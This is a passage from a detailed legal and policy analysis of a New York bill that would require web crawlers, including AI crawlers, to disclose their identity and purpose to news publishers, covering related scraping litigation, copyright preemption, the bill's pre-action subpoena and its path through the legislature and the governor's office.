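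Alsup also followed *Intel* in holding that the cost of keeping intruders out isn't an injury to the server. The cost of Kennedy's defensive technology therefore wouldn't count in a California trespass case, though it might count as economic harm under New York's bill. When X argued that selling access through other people's IP addresses was deceptive, Alsup answered that internet users have no duty to identify themselves by a given address. New York's bill would create a duty to identify oneself, but by user-agent string rather than IP address.

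Many news sites ban scraping in their terms of use, but a contract claim needs an agreement, and a crawler doesn't click "I agree". Courts may still hold an operator to terms it knew about. Verio lost on this point because it saw Register.com's terms every time it looked up a domain name, and Judge Alsup found that Bright Data knew X's terms too. X's contract claim failed anyway because X hadn't shown any damage from the access itself. A publisher that doesn't know who runs a crawler also can't show what the operator knew.

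Copyright law gives publishers a claim over copied articles, whether or not the crawler was disguised. It doesn't protect the facts in an article or the server that holds it, and AI companies defend training as fair use, a legal exception for some unlicensed copying. Copyright law also doesn't require the crawler's operator to disclose why it wants the article.

The main federal computer-access law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing a computer without authorization. It is hard to apply to ordinary news sites, because the federal appeals court for the western states held in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022) that the law probably doesn't cover scraping pages open to everyone. A private plaintiff usually also has to show at least $5,000 in losses.

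The same court recently made the law harder to use against AI agents. Amazon had told Perplexity not to let its AI assistant use the Amazon store, and Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string that would let Amazon identify and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon won a preliminary injunction in March 2026. The appeals court threw it out on 4 August because the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The law firm ZwillGen stresses that the court decided only that these facts didn't show access by Perplexity, and left open whether Perplexity had acted without authorization.

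New York's bill uses the word "deploy" instead of "access", and the Amazon ruling wouldn't bind a court in New York. But an AI company would surely cite the ruling to argue that its customers had deployed the agent.

### The anti-circumvention cases

Plaintiffs have had more success with section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to copyrighted works. Congress passed it in 1998, mainly with copy protection in mind. Reddit, Google and Ziff Davis have sued scraping or AI companies under it, with different results.

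Ziff Davis accused OpenAI of circumventing its robots.txt files. Judge Sidney Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, compared such files to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass". He reasoned that a sign doesn't control access to the lawn, and that walking past it isn't circumvention. In a separate order that December, Stein refused to let Ziff Davis try the claim again with more detail about robots.txt.

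Reddit and Google both complained about SerpApi, which sells data scraped from Google's search results. Google protects those results with SearchGuard, which uses CAPTCHAs and other challenges to distinguish people from software. Reddit also sued Perplexity for using SerpApi to collect Reddit posts from those results.

On 31 July 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan let most of Reddit's DMCA claims go ahead, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). SerpApi argued that SearchGuard couldn't be controlling access to pages that anyone could read. The judge disagreed, comparing SearchGuard to a facial-recognition lock that opens for residents but not for visitors. Reddit alleged that SerpApi got past SearchGuard with proxies and fake user-agent strings. The judge also let the claim against Perplexity proceed because Reddit alleged that Perplexity ran the searches itself.

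Google has done worse with its own case in California, although it built SearchGuard. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the whole complaint on 20 July. Section 1201 covers only barriers that protect copyrighted works and that the copyright owners have authorized. Most of what Google shows belongs to others or isn't copyrighted. After Google revised its complaint, SerpApi (2026) pointed out in a brief that the only works Google identified were photographs of the baseball players Babe Ruth and Willie Mays, and that the Ruth photograph, from 1921, is in the public domain.

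Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's revised complaint in November. *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that she gave Google until 30 November to amend it again, and that she did not rule that SerpApi's scraping was lawful.

A newspaper is in a better position than Google, since it owns or licenses most of its articles and can put up its own barrier. If a scraper gets around its CAPTCHAs, the Reddit ruling gives it a promising claim, with damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. That claim overlaps a good deal with New York's bill. But both SerpApi rulings concern only whether the complaints could proceed, and a publisher with only a robots.txt file would have Stein's ruling against it. A small newspaper that can't afford a serious barrier would gain the most from the bill, because the bill doesn't require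 one.

### Whether copyright law would displace the bill

Federal copyright law preempts (displaces) some state laws, and an operator sued under the bill would probably raise this as a defense. Under the main test, in Section 301 of the Copyright Act, a state law claim is preempted if it concerns the kind of work copyright covers and protects a right equivalent to one of copyright's own, such as the right to stop copying. News articles clearly meet the first condition, so the dispute would be about the second. A state claim usually survives if it has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim.

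*ML Genius v. Google* (2022) is a useful precedent for operators. The lyrics site Genius suspected Google of copying its transcriptions, so it hid a pattern in their apostrophes that spelled "red handed" in Morse code. The pattern turned up in Google's search results. Genius didn't own the lyrics, so it sued for breach of its terms of use, which banned commercial copying. The appeals court that covers New York held that copyright law preempted the claim, because Genius was in substance trying to stop copying. The decision is a summary order, which doesn't bind later courts, but judges can follow it.

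New York could reply that its bill doesn't ban copying, since an operator that makes the disclosures can copy every article on a site without violating it. This reply is strong because Genius wanted to ban the copying itself. The state would add that the bill has two extra elements, the failure to disclose and the harm.

Courts disagree about how much such elements matter. Crowell's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a federal judge in California ruled in *Reddit v. Anthropic* that copyright law didn't preempt any of Reddit's state claims over scraping for AI training, including trespass to chattels. Reddit had accused Anthropic of bypassing technical safeguards and misrepresenting its compliance, which the judge found went beyond copying.

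The Manhattan judge in Reddit's case against SerpApi reached nearly the opposite result. Loeb & Loeb explain that the judge dismissed Reddit's unfair competition and unjust enrichment claims because both were about unauthorized copying, and getting around SearchGuard wasn't a sufficient extra element. Judge Stein, also in Manhattan, had already rejected Ziff Davis's attempt to save an unjust enrichment claim by complaining of "use" instead of "reproduction". These rulings suggest that disguise alone may not be enough for New York's bill to survive a challenge, which might well come before the same federal court.

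Server burden is a safer extra element. Copyright law doesn't govern whether a newspaper's site stays online, and a crawler can overload a server without keeping any articles. Relying on lost readers is riskier for the state, because when a chatbot's summary replaces a visit, the loss comes from what the company did with the article, which is close to the kind of harm copyright addresses.

An operator could also argue that the bill obstructs Congress's goals for copyright law. This argument, called conflict preemption, can defeat a state law even if it passes the extra-element test. In the Bright Data case, the Northern District of California held that letting X control who could copy its users' posts, which X didn't own, would obstruct the Copyright Act. Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View of Copyright Preemption in Data Scraping Case* (2024) called the ruling arguably a significant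 departure from years of decisions about extra elements. In November 2024, Alsup let X pursue claims about access to its systems but again rejected those about scraped data, according to MLex's *California federal judge limits X Corp. data-scraping case to claims over access* (2024).

*X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that Alsup borrowed his approach from the federal appeals court that covers New York. In *In re Jackson* (2020), the rapper 50 Cent sued fellow rapper Rick Ross for using his voice and stage name on a mixtape. The appeals court held that federal copyright law preempted the claim, partly because the claim served no substantial state interest distinct from the interests behind copyright law.

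New York can name such interests, including keeping news sites working and making crawlers identify themselves honestly, but Gianaris's memo makes that argument harder. His complaint that tech companies "free ride" on journalists' work helps the attorney general argue that lost readers are economic harm, but it also makes the bill look like extra copyright protection for news. The bill's definition of a covered news source also repeats the phrase "labor, skill, and money" from *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), in which the Supreme Court stopped a news agency from taking a rival's stories. Little of the doctrine from that case has survived modern copyright law.

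The bill would probably survive a preemption challenge when a disguised crawler overloads a server. The state's position is much weaker when the only harm is lost readers, though a judge might avoid the problem by reading "economic harm" narrowly. If a court instead found those words preempted, section 1755 would let it strike them and keep the ban on damaging or burdening a site. The bill would then not cover a disguised crawler that took readers without straining the server.

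## The subpoena for identifying a crawler's operator

The attorney general and newspapers can do little about a hidden crawler until they know who runs it, and a newspaper's log contains only an IP address. Section 1754(2) of the bill would let publishers find out more with a pre-action subpoena, an order to hand over information before anyone has filed a lawsuit.

Suppose an Albany newspaper finds that one address requested 40,000 articles overnight under Chrome's name. Under the New York State Senate's text, the process would go like this:

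1. The newspaper looks up which company the address belongs to and drafts a subpoena to that company.
2. It takes the draft to the clerk of the supreme court, which in New York is the main trial court. If the court has no clerk, a judge does the clerk's part.
3. The clerk signs the subpoena "within a reasonable period of time" and returns it to the newspaper.
4. The newspaper delivers it to the company, which has to disclose whatever it has that would identify the "alleged violator". The company also has to preserve any relevant evidence.

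The bill gives the clerk no grounds for refusing to issue the subpoena. The newspaper wouldn't have to show that the crawler did harm, or even swear that its account is true. Nobody would have to notify the person behind the crawler, who might first hear of the subpoena from the newspaper's lawyer. The bill doesn't limit what the newspaper can do with the name. Martinez and colleagues point out that the newspaper could send a cease-and-desist letter or bring other claims.

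The company could still ask a judge to quash (cancel) the subpoena under New York's general rules. So could its customer, if the customer found out in time.

### New York's ordinary rule

The newspaper would request the subpoena under CPLR 3102(c), an existing state rule of civil procedure. That rule is much stricter. It allows disclosure before a lawsuit "only by court order", according to the New York State Senate's *Method of obtaining disclosure* (2025), and judges grant the order only to someone who shows a viable claim.

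In *Matter of Holland v 640 Columbia Owner LLC* (2025), Justice Aaron Maslow refused to let a man have an expert test a freight elevator in Brooklyn. The man said its gate or door had fallen on him, but the only account of the accident was one sentence from his lawyer. Maslow required a statement from someone with firsthand knowledge, detailed enough to show a claim. He quoted an older ruling that the rule's limits protect innocent people from costly procedures based on "mere suspicion". People can't use the rule to find out whether they have a claim.

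The bill therefore invokes a rule that requires a judge's order and then tells a clerk to sign. The specific instruction to the clerk may replace the general rule. NetChoice's *Letter of Opposition to NY S.9934A/A.11292* (2026) reads the bill this way and objects that publishers could get names "without any evidentiary basis". Alternatively, "pursuant to" may bring in the ordinary requirements, so that the clerk signs only after the newspaper has met them. The first reading fits the text better, because the clerk "shall" sign. A judge deciding whether to quash a subpoena might still prefer the second, which would make the bill easier to defend under the First Amendment.

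The ordinary rule would also raise the question of which lawsuit the newspaper is preparing. The April version of the bill let publishers sue for their losses or $10,000 per violation, whichever was greater, and they could use the subpoena to find out whom to sue. Lawmakers later removed the right to sue but kept the subpoena. A press release from the New York News Publishers Association still praises the bill's "meaningful private right of action", which the final text doesn't contain.

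The newspaper would now have to be preparing an older claim, such as trespass to chattels or breach of its terms of use. If a judge applied the ordinary rule, the newspaper would need facts to support that claim, which may be harder to find than facts showing a violation of the bill. A newspaper that lost readers to a disguised crawler but had no trouble with its server would have a weak trespass claim. It might not get the operator's name, even though the attorney general might have a case against that operator.

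### The copyright subpoena

Lawmakers took most of the subpoena provision's wording from federal copyright law. Section 512(h) of Title 17 of the U.S. Code lets a copyright owner ask a court clerk for a subpoena "for identification of an alleged infringer". The bill uses the same phrase but replaces "infringer" with "violator", and it closely copies the federal instructions to the clerk and the service provider.

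The bill leaves out the federal safeguards. Under federal law, a copyright owner seeking a subpoena must submit a notice that identifies the work and the infringing material and includes a statement of good faith. The owner must also swear to use the name it obtains only to protect its copyright.

| | New York's bill | CPLR 3102(c) | Section 512(h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the request | a clerk | a judge | a clerk |
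| What the applicant has to provide | nothing specified | facts that support a claim | a detailed notice and a sworn declaration |
| Notice to the person | none required | judges have required it for anonymous speakers | none required |
| Limits on using the name | none | none in the rule itself | only to protect copyright |
| Who has to answer | companies that carry traffic, possibly hosts | anyone with the information | hosts, but not pure carriers |

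The last row of the table reflects the bill's odd choice of definition for "service provider". Section 512 defines the term twice. The narrow definition, in 512(k)(1)(A), covers companies that carry material between points a user chooses, without changing the content. The wide one, which applies to copyright subpoenas, covers any "provider of online services or network access". New York's bill copies the narrow definition almost word for word, adding only broadcast communications, some extra words for "user" and an explicit mention of internet access services.

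Federal law doesn't allow copyright subpoenas to internet providers that only carry their customers' traffic. Judge Douglas Ginsburg (2003) wrote the leading opinion, in *Recording Industry Association of America, Inc. v. Verizon Internet Services, Inc*. The association wanted the names of two Verizon customers who seemed to be sharing large numbers of music files. Ginsburg explained that the copyright owner's notice has to identify material for the provider to remove or block. The songs were on the customers' own computers, so Verizon had nothing to remove, and the subpoenas were invalid. Judge Morgan Christen (2025), writing for the federal appeals court for the western states, reached the same result in *In re Subpoena Internet Subscribers*, which involved customers of the cable company Cox.

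These rulings don't make New York's subpoena invalid, because the bill doesn't require a removal notice, but they do make it unusually easy to get by comparison. Film studios and record companies now generally sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask a federal judge for permission to subpoena the internet provider. Under the bill, a newspaper could get the same kind of information from a clerk without suing anyone.

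### Cable customers

If the address belongs to a cable company's customer, a subpoena signed only by a clerk probably wouldn't be enough. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection of subscriber privacy*, a cable operator may identify a customer in response to such a subpoena only if the customer consents or a court orders it. The operator must also notify the customer of any court order. A customer whose cable company breaks these rules can sue for at least $1,000, plus legal fees and possibly punitive damages.

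Cable companies in New York have insisted on a court order before identifying a customer. In *Matter of Cohen v CSC Holdings, LLC-Cablevision* (2015), a dentist wanted to sue over an anonymous Yelp review that accused him of drilling out a piece of the reviewer's tongue. A first court order got him the reviewer's IP address from Yelp. Cablevision could match the address to a customer, but it maintained that federal law required a court order. Justice F. Dana Winslow granted one after finding that the dentist had a viable libel claim.

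New York's bill requires a clerk to sign whatever subpoena a publisher submits. The clerk hasn't really authorized the disclosure, so the subpoena is a poor substitute for a court order. Copyright subpoenas avoid this problem because Congress required providers to obey them "notwithstanding any other provision of law". New York can't override a federal statute that way.

The protection covers cable operators and their sister companies but not, for example, an independent mobile network. In *Klimas v. Comcast* (2006), the federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that it doesn't apply to broadband internet. The ruling seems to conflict with the text, which includes other communications services that use the cable company's facilities. It also doesn't bind courts in New York.

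### Following three crawlers

How far the Albany newspaper gets would depend on where the 40,000 requests came from.

If the crawler's requests came from a rented cloud server, the IP address belongs to the cloud company, which knows who pays for the server. The company could refuse to answer the subpoena by arguing that it isn't a "service provider", because the bill's definition covers companies that carry traffic and its main business is renting out computers that store data and run programs. Lawmakers copied that definition from federal law, where the definition immediately after it is wider and would include the cloud company.

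The newspaper would reply that the cloud company also provides the server's internet connection and carries the articles over it unchanged. The definition doesn't exclude companies that do other things too. This is a decent argument, but lawmakers left the point in doubt, and it is important because a cloud server is one of the most obvious places to run a crawler.

If the subpoena works, the newspaper learns who rents the server. That could be a scraper for hire that sells the articles to an AI company. The newspaper couldn't use a second subpoena to find the buyer, because a business that collects and sells pages isn't a carrier. If the cloud company successfully fights the subpoena, the newspaper can still ask a judge to order disclosure under CPLR 3102(c), which isn't limited to carriers. Judges have used that rule to make Google and Yelp disclose information about anonymous users.

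The second crawler uses a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts a customer's traffic and sends it through the VPN company's servers, so the newspaper sees only the VPN's address. A VPN company fits the definition better than a cloud host because it mainly carries other people's traffic unchanged. But it only has to disclose information it has. Many VPN companies advertise that they keep no record of which customer used which address, and many customers may share one address at the same time.

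Such a company could truthfully answer that it doesn't know. The duty to preserve evidence wouldn't help, because it applies only to evidence the company already possesses and doesn't make it start keeping records. The newspaper could try the data center that houses the VPN's server, but the data center could identify only the VPN company, so the newspaper couldn't trace the crawler any further.

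If a crawler uses residential proxies, the subpoena may identify the wrong person. The internet provider might name a customer in Schenectady who installed a free app without noticing that it sells access to the home's connection, or who owns a hacked device. That customer didn't deploy the crawler, so they shouldn't be liable under the bill, but they could still get a threatening letter from a newspaper that mistakes them for the crawler's operator.

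The newspaper would then have to find out which proxy company used the connection, which the internet provider's customer records won't show. If the household helped find the app responsible, the newspaper could try to subpoena the proxy company, which arguably routes traffic as a VPN does. But the proxy company may be abroad, where a subpoena from a New York clerk has little legal force.

A crawler that rotates through proxies might also spread its 40,000 requests over 10,000 homes. The bill doesn't limit how many names a publisher can request, but Maslow noted that an order under the ordinary rule must be narrow.

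Mistakes about time can also point to the wrong home, because internet providers reassign IP addresses. In the dentist's case, the petition gave the time of the review to the second, but in Pacific daylight time, although the date was January 13, when the West Coast is on standard time. Nothing in the ruling suggests that Cablevision named the wrong customer, but a one-hour error could lead a provider to do so if the address was reassigned within that hour.

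A household with cable internet would probably hear about the request and have a judge review it first, but one with another kind of provider might get neither protection.

### Anonymity and the need for a name

In a letter quoted by Alajaji and Noble, EFF and its co-signers object that the bill would let publishers unmask people "without any showing of misconduct or actual injury". That describes the text accurately. The publisher must be seeking an "alleged violator", and a violation requires harm, but the bill doesn't make the publisher explain or support the allegation. The signers go too far when they call publishers' authority "unchecked", since a provider or customer can ask a judge to quash the subpoena.

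That check works only if someone uses it. In the Cox case, the film company Capstone Studios subpoenaed the names of 29 customers, and only one objected. Cox gave Capstone the other 28 customers' information, according to IPWatchdog's *Ninth Circuit Says Copyright Owner Can’t Subpoena Cox for Names of Users* (2025), and the courts later ruled the subpoena invalid.

Site owners whom lawmakers probably didn't have in mind could also use the subpoena. For example, a foreign state broadcaster that qualified as a covered news source could ask a clerk for a subpoena to find out which exile group was copying its site.

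Courts usually protect anonymous speakers from this kind of request. In *Greenbaum v. Google, Inc* (2007), available on FindLaw, a Long Island school board member wanted Google to identify a blogger and her commenters. Justice Marcy Friedman followed the part of New Jersey's *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001) test that requires giving an anonymous speaker notice and a chance to object. The full test also requires evidence for every element of the claim, and the judge then weighs the strength of the case against the speaker's right to anonymity. Friedman didn't decide how much evidence New York should require. She refused the request because the comments, including one that called the board member a bigot, were protected opinion.

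In *Matter of Cohen v Google, Inc* (2009), Justice Joan Madden ordered Google to identify a blogger who had called a model a "skank". Google had emailed the blogger, who opposed the request anonymously through a lawyer. Madden thought New York's ordinary rule already seemed to address the constitutional concerns, because it requires a viable claim. On its plainest reading, the bill drops that requirement, so her reasoning makes it look vulnerable.

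Crawler operators have a weaker claim to anonymity than bloggers, because fetching an article isn't the same as publishing an opinion. A closer comparison is *Sony Music v. Does* (2004), in which a federal judge in Manhattan gave limited First Amendment protection to people who shared music files. The record companies still had to make a concrete showing of a claim, and the judge considered how specific their request was and whether they could get the names another way. A reporter or researcher who runs a crawler could reasonably ask for at least that much protection.

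Courts haven't settled whether a clerk can order this kind of disclosure without those safeguards. Verizon argued that the copyright subpoena violated the First Amendment because it lacked them. The trial judge disagreed, and Ginsburg didn't need to decide the point. New York's subpoena has fewer safeguards than the one Verizon challenged.

Publishers argue that they can't sue a crawler's operator or report it to the attorney general if they know only its IP address. The News/Media Alliance said the bill would give publishers "the tools they need to defend themselves", according to TV Technology's *New York Cracks Down on AI Bots*. PPC Land's *New York passes bill forcing AI crawlers to identify themselves* adds that publishers wouldn't have to wait for a government agency to act. The attorney general can also issue subpoenas, but only in cases the office chooses to investigate.

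Speed also matters because internet providers eventually delete their address records. The dentist got his order against Cablevision more than five months after the review appeared. A newspaper would be quicker because it would already have the IP address and could skip the first of his two court orders, but a judge would still need time to consider the request.

These are good reasons for a subpoena, but they don't justify issuing one without evidence. A newspaper whose site slowed down could describe the slowdown in a sworn statement and attach an extract from its log with little extra work. The provider could preserve its records while it notified the customer and a judge considered any objection.

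## How the bill was drafted, amended and passed, and what the governor can do

The bill isn't in force. Governor Hochul hadn't signed it when Martinez and colleagues reported on it on 13 October 2026, and it would take effect on the ninetieth day after becoming law, so it couldn't take effect before January 2027. No report of a signature, a veto or an agreement to change the bill had appeared by 5 December.

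Hochul may have acted on the bill without anyone reporting it. On 23 November she finished a batch of 61 bills, signing 40 and vetoing 21, according to *Full list* (Clark, 2026), an issue of the Albany newsletter Capitol Confidential. The newsletter lists Senator Gianaris among the people it mentions, so one of his bills was probably in the batch. But he is the Senate's deputy majority leader and sponsors many bills, and the free part of the newsletter doesn't identify which one it was. The lack of other coverage suggests that it was a different bill, because newspapers lobbied for the crawler bill and would probably have reported its signing or veto.

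### Drafting and passage

The News/Media Alliance and the New York News Publishers Association led the work to "draft and promote" the bill, according to Feedbagel's *New York Senate Passes First-of-its-Kind Bill*, which appears to summarize the Alliance's own announcement. The Alliance has an interest in taking credit, but the claim is plausible because interest groups often bring lawmakers a draft, and the April text protected only print and digital publications, the outlets these two groups represent.

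Gianaris introduced the bill on 16 April, and the Senate sent it to its Internet and Technology Committee. Steven Otis, who chairs the Assembly's Science and Technology Committee, introduced a companion bill through the Rules Committee on 8 May. Otis's bill, as published by the New York State Senate, already put the attorney general in charge of enforcement, while Gianaris's still let publishers sue. Gianaris amended his bill to match on 12 May.

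The sponsors had probably settled the change before either date. New York's bill drafters number each version of a text, and the amended Senate bill has a lower number (15525-02) than Otis's bill (15525-03). So the drafters apparently wrote the Senate amendment first, although Otis's bill came out four days earlier.

Otis's committee approved his bill on 13 May and sent it to the Codes Committee, which reviews bills that carry penalties. A week later, according to FastDemocracy's *A 11292* (2026), Codes sent it on to the Rules Committee, which decides what reaches the floor late in the session. The Senate committee approved Gianaris's bill by 6 votes to 1 on 21 May, and the full Senate passed it by 60 to 1 on 2 June. Both houses have to pass the same bill, so on 5 June the Assembly replaced its own with the Senate's and passed it, 50 days after the process began.

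Mark Walczyk, a Republican, was the only senator to vote no. The New York State Senate (2026) also recorded one member as absent and one as excused. PPC Land calls the margins in both houses "near-unanimous", but it gives no count for the Assembly.

New York's legislature passes many bills almost unanimously, so the Senate's margin doesn't show unusually strong support for this one. On the day of the crawler vote, senators also voted 61 to 0 to let the town clerk of Bethany live outside the town, and 59 to 2 for a property tax exemption in Olean.

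### What changed between April and May

The table compares the New York State Senate's April text with the amended text that both houses passed.

| | April text (S9934) | Amended text (S9934A) |
|---|---|---|
| Who could go to court | publishers | the attorney general |
| Money | the publisher's actual loss or $10,000 per violation, whichever was greater, plus legal fees | up to $15,000 per day for each violation, paid to the state |
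| Proof of injury | no special rule | not needed once the court finds a violation |
| Protected outlets | websites of print and digital publications | websites "or any other relevant source" of publications and broadcasters |
| Monthly audience of 1,000 in New York | users or subscribers | viewers, listeners, users or subscribers |
| Who could be liable | any "person", including a government body | any "operator", which leaves governments out |
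| When to disclose | before access | before access or at the time |
| How fast the clerk signs a subpoena | "expeditiously" | "within a reasonable period of time" |

The definition of a crawler, the harm test, the 90-day delay and the duty to disclose every possible use of an article all stayed the same.

The change in enforcement hurt publishers the most. The April text set a minimum award of $10,000, while the amended text sets a maximum penalty of $15,000. Suppose a disguised crawler cost an Albany newspaper $800 in extra hosting. Under the April text, the newspaper could have sued the operator and collected $10,000 plus its legal fees. Under the amended text, it could only complain to the attorney general, and the state would keep any penalty.

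The minimum would have especially helped publishers because they have little evidence of how much money hidden crawlers cost them. A newspaper would still have had to show that the crawling was harmful, but not how much it had lost.

A small newspaper might still be better off with the amended text. It may not be able to pay a lawyer for years in the hope of recovering the fees, while the attorney general's office has its own lawyers and investigators. But the office would have to choose the newspaper's case over many others.

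The amendment removed the private right to sue, so operators would face one enforcer instead of hundreds of possible plaintiffs. Lawmakers may have made this change because businesses tend to fight hardest against laws that let private parties sue for a fixed minimum. The amendment also extended the bill's protection to television and radio stations, which would have added many more plaintiffs if the right to sue had stayed.

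The amended text fixed a drafting mistake by accepting disclosure at the time of access. The April text required "prior disclosure" but also required crawlers to identify themselves in the user-agent string, which reaches the server with the request. A crawler that sent an accurate string could therefore have disclosed too late.

Some accounts of the bill still describe the April text. The News/Media Alliance, a publishers' association, praised the right to sue in a statement more than three weeks after Gianaris had removed that right from the bill. On 8 June, Bloomberg Government quoted the ban with the April term "covered news site" instead of the amended "covered news source". The letter A at the end of S9934A marks the amended text.

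In the Alliance's statement, David Donovan of the state broadcasters' association said the bill prohibits using stealth crawlers to take a broadcaster's content "without permission or payment". This is also a mistake, because neither version of the bill requires permission or payment.

### Supporters and opponents

The bill's organized support comes from the news industry. Its supporters include the two publishers' groups, the New York State Broadcasters Association, and Advance Media New York, which publishes The Post-Standard in Syracuse. The broadcasters may have joined later than the publishers, since Feedbagel doesn't credit them with any of the drafting and the April text didn't cover their stations.

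The bill's opponents went public late. NetChoice wrote to Assembly leaders on 4 June, two days after the Senate vote. EFF joined a group of 18 civil society organizations in writing to Governor Hochul, and Alajaji and Noble published that letter on 3 August, almost two months after the bill passed. The Internet Archive has also asked for a veto.

NetChoice's letter seems to be the first public objection to the bill, although lobbyists may have raised concerns in private. The 60 senators who voted for the bill probably hadn't heard much about its effect on archivists and reporters, so their votes don't show that they considered and rejected those objections. Hochul has had months to consider both sides.

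### When the governor's deadline starts

After the Assembly passed the bill, it went back to the Senate, where it began. The Senate formally delivers a bill to the governor later, usually when the governor's office asks for it. Clark says Hochul had "called up" the 61 bills in the November batch.

This arrangement spreads out the governor's work. Lawmakers passed more than 750 bills in the 2026 session, and Hochul said there was a long process for prioritizing them (Hughes, 2026, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*). On 8 October, more than half were still waiting for her (King, 2026, *Hochul has yet to act on more than half the bills*). King called such delays common and said politics plays a part, especially in an election year.

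Under the state constitution, the governor has ten days from delivery to sign or veto a bill, not counting Sundays. If she does neither, the bill becomes law without her signature. Once the legislature has adjourned for good, normally around the end of the year, she has 30 days from the adjournment to act. If she does nothing in that time, the bill dies, which is called a pocket veto.

The legislature can take months to deliver a bill to the governor. A 2025 bill on how state and local agencies use AI passed its last vote on 16 June, but the Senate didn't deliver it until 8 December, according to Plural Policy (2025). Hochul signed it on 19 December, the last of the ten days she had to act.

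PPC Land's timeline is almost certainly wrong that the Senate delivered the crawler bill to Governor Hochul on 5 June, the day the Assembly passed it. Her ten days to act would have ended on 17 June, and the bill would have become law if she had done nothing, but it was still awaiting her signature in October. PPC Land also reports that the Assembly returned the bill to the Senate on 5 June, and the site probably treated passage by both houses as delivery to the governor.

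### Sign, veto or negotiate

If Hochul signs the unchanged bill on 31 December 2026, for example, it will take effect on 31 March 2027. *New York Ends Legislative Session Focused on Surveillance Pricing and Website Crawlers* (2026), an alert from the law firm Clark Hill, gives the delay as 180 days, but the bill's last section says "the ninetieth day". PPC Land estimated that the bill would take effect in early September 2026, assuming that she would sign it in June.

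If Governor Kathy Hochul vetoes the bill, two-thirds of each house could override her. That would take 42 votes in the Senate, where 60 senators voted for the bill in June. But overrides are "unheard of in Albany", according to New York Focus' *Here's Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (2025), and lawmakers let her vetoes of more than 60 unanimously passed bills stand that year. The sponsors would more likely have to introduce a new bill in January, when a newly elected legislature begins its two-year term.

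Hochul can't strike out one clause and sign the rest, because New York governors have that power only over spending. If she likes the naming requirement but not the purpose disclosure, she has to negotiate a chapter amendment. She and the legislature's leaders agree on changes, she signs the bill as it passed, and lawmakers pass the changes the following year. Clark Hill notes that chapter amendments once corrected typos and small errors but have become more substantive.

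Lawmakers could amend the bill to address several of the opponents' objections while keeping its main idea. For instance, they could limit the definition of a crawler to automated software, or require publishers to give a judge some evidence before getting a subpoena. An exemption for research or archiving would be harder to negotiate.

Until lawmakers pass the amendment, the original text is the law, and it would take effect after 90 days even if they hadn't finished. If Hochul signed in late December, they would have until late March. The new legislature wouldn't be legally bound by the old one's deal, but lawmakers usually keep these agreements because they need the governor's cooperation on later bills. The amendment could also postpone the effective date.

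Clark Hill predicted in June that Hochul would probably not act on any of the session's bills until after the November election, and would then probably amend this one. She had acted on hundreds of bills by early October, so the predicted timing was wrong for the session as a whole, though it may still have been right for the crawler bill.

### Hochul's record

In 2025 the legislature passed 856 bills. Hochul vetoed 140 and negotiated amendments to 88 more, according to New York Focus. The other 73% became law as passed.

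The governor cited a lack of money in about half of her vetoes. That reason hardly applies to the crawler bill, which creates no agency or program and would cost the state little beyond the attorney general's time. On that basis, its chances of being signed looked better than the average bill's.

The long wait, however, suggests a higher risk of a veto. Hochul's first confirmed veto of 2026 came on 20 November, so she had apparently signed every bill she had acted on before then. She then vetoed 21 of the 61 bills in the November batch, or 34%, and negotiated amendments to at least five others. Clark calls it the first batch with several controversial bills. If she vetoes the same share of the year's bills as in 2025, the total would be about 120, or roughly three in ten of those still waiting in early October. The 27% figure therefore probably understates the risk for a bill still waiting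 then. But a late decision isn't always a bad sign, as the 2025 bill on government use of AI shows.

One of the bills Hochul vetoed in November resembles the crawler bill. It would have required generative AI systems to warn users that answers might be wrong. Lawmakers had passed it almost unanimously, according to *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026). Its two sponsors introduced it after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including the two sponsors. Tech trade groups lobbied against the bill, and Netflix and the Motion Picture Association also lobbied Hochul about it.

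Hochul wrote that she supported "smart guardrails on AI" but that the bill took an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach". It would have covered artistic and expressive content that nobody expects to be factual, and she thought this might violate free-speech protections.

The governor could make a similar complaint about the crawler bill, which requires the same disclosures from an AI company collecting training data and a reporter checking a newspaper's prices. Both bills would compel speech, and NetChoice wrote letters against both. But the warning in the other bill would have appeared in front of every user, sometimes next to creative work. A crawler's disclosures would go only to the publisher whose server it was using, and the operator would face a penalty only if the crawling was harmful. So the free-speech argument for a veto is weaker for the crawler bill, except as it applies to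 journalists and researchers.

Hochul has signed some bills that regulate AI companies. In October she signed one that bars chatbots from posing as friends or romantic partners of minors, according to News 12's *Hochul signs bills to fight baby monitor hacking, AI chatbot dangers* (2026). In December 2025 she signed several bills on AI and social media but rejected one on health data privacy. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025) describes her as carefully balancing progressive policies with those backed by industry. The crawler bill is hard to classify in those terms because one industry supports it and another opposes it.

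Hochul also vetoed a 2025 bill that would have kept a requirement for limited liability companies to report their real owners, after the Trump administration had exempted domestic companies from the federal version. She objected that the bill would impose a duty "not required under federal law". The same objection could apply to the crawler bill, since federal law doesn't require crawlers to identify themselves either. However, the companies bill mostly affected New York businesses, while many of the operators that the crawler bill would regulate are based elsewhere.

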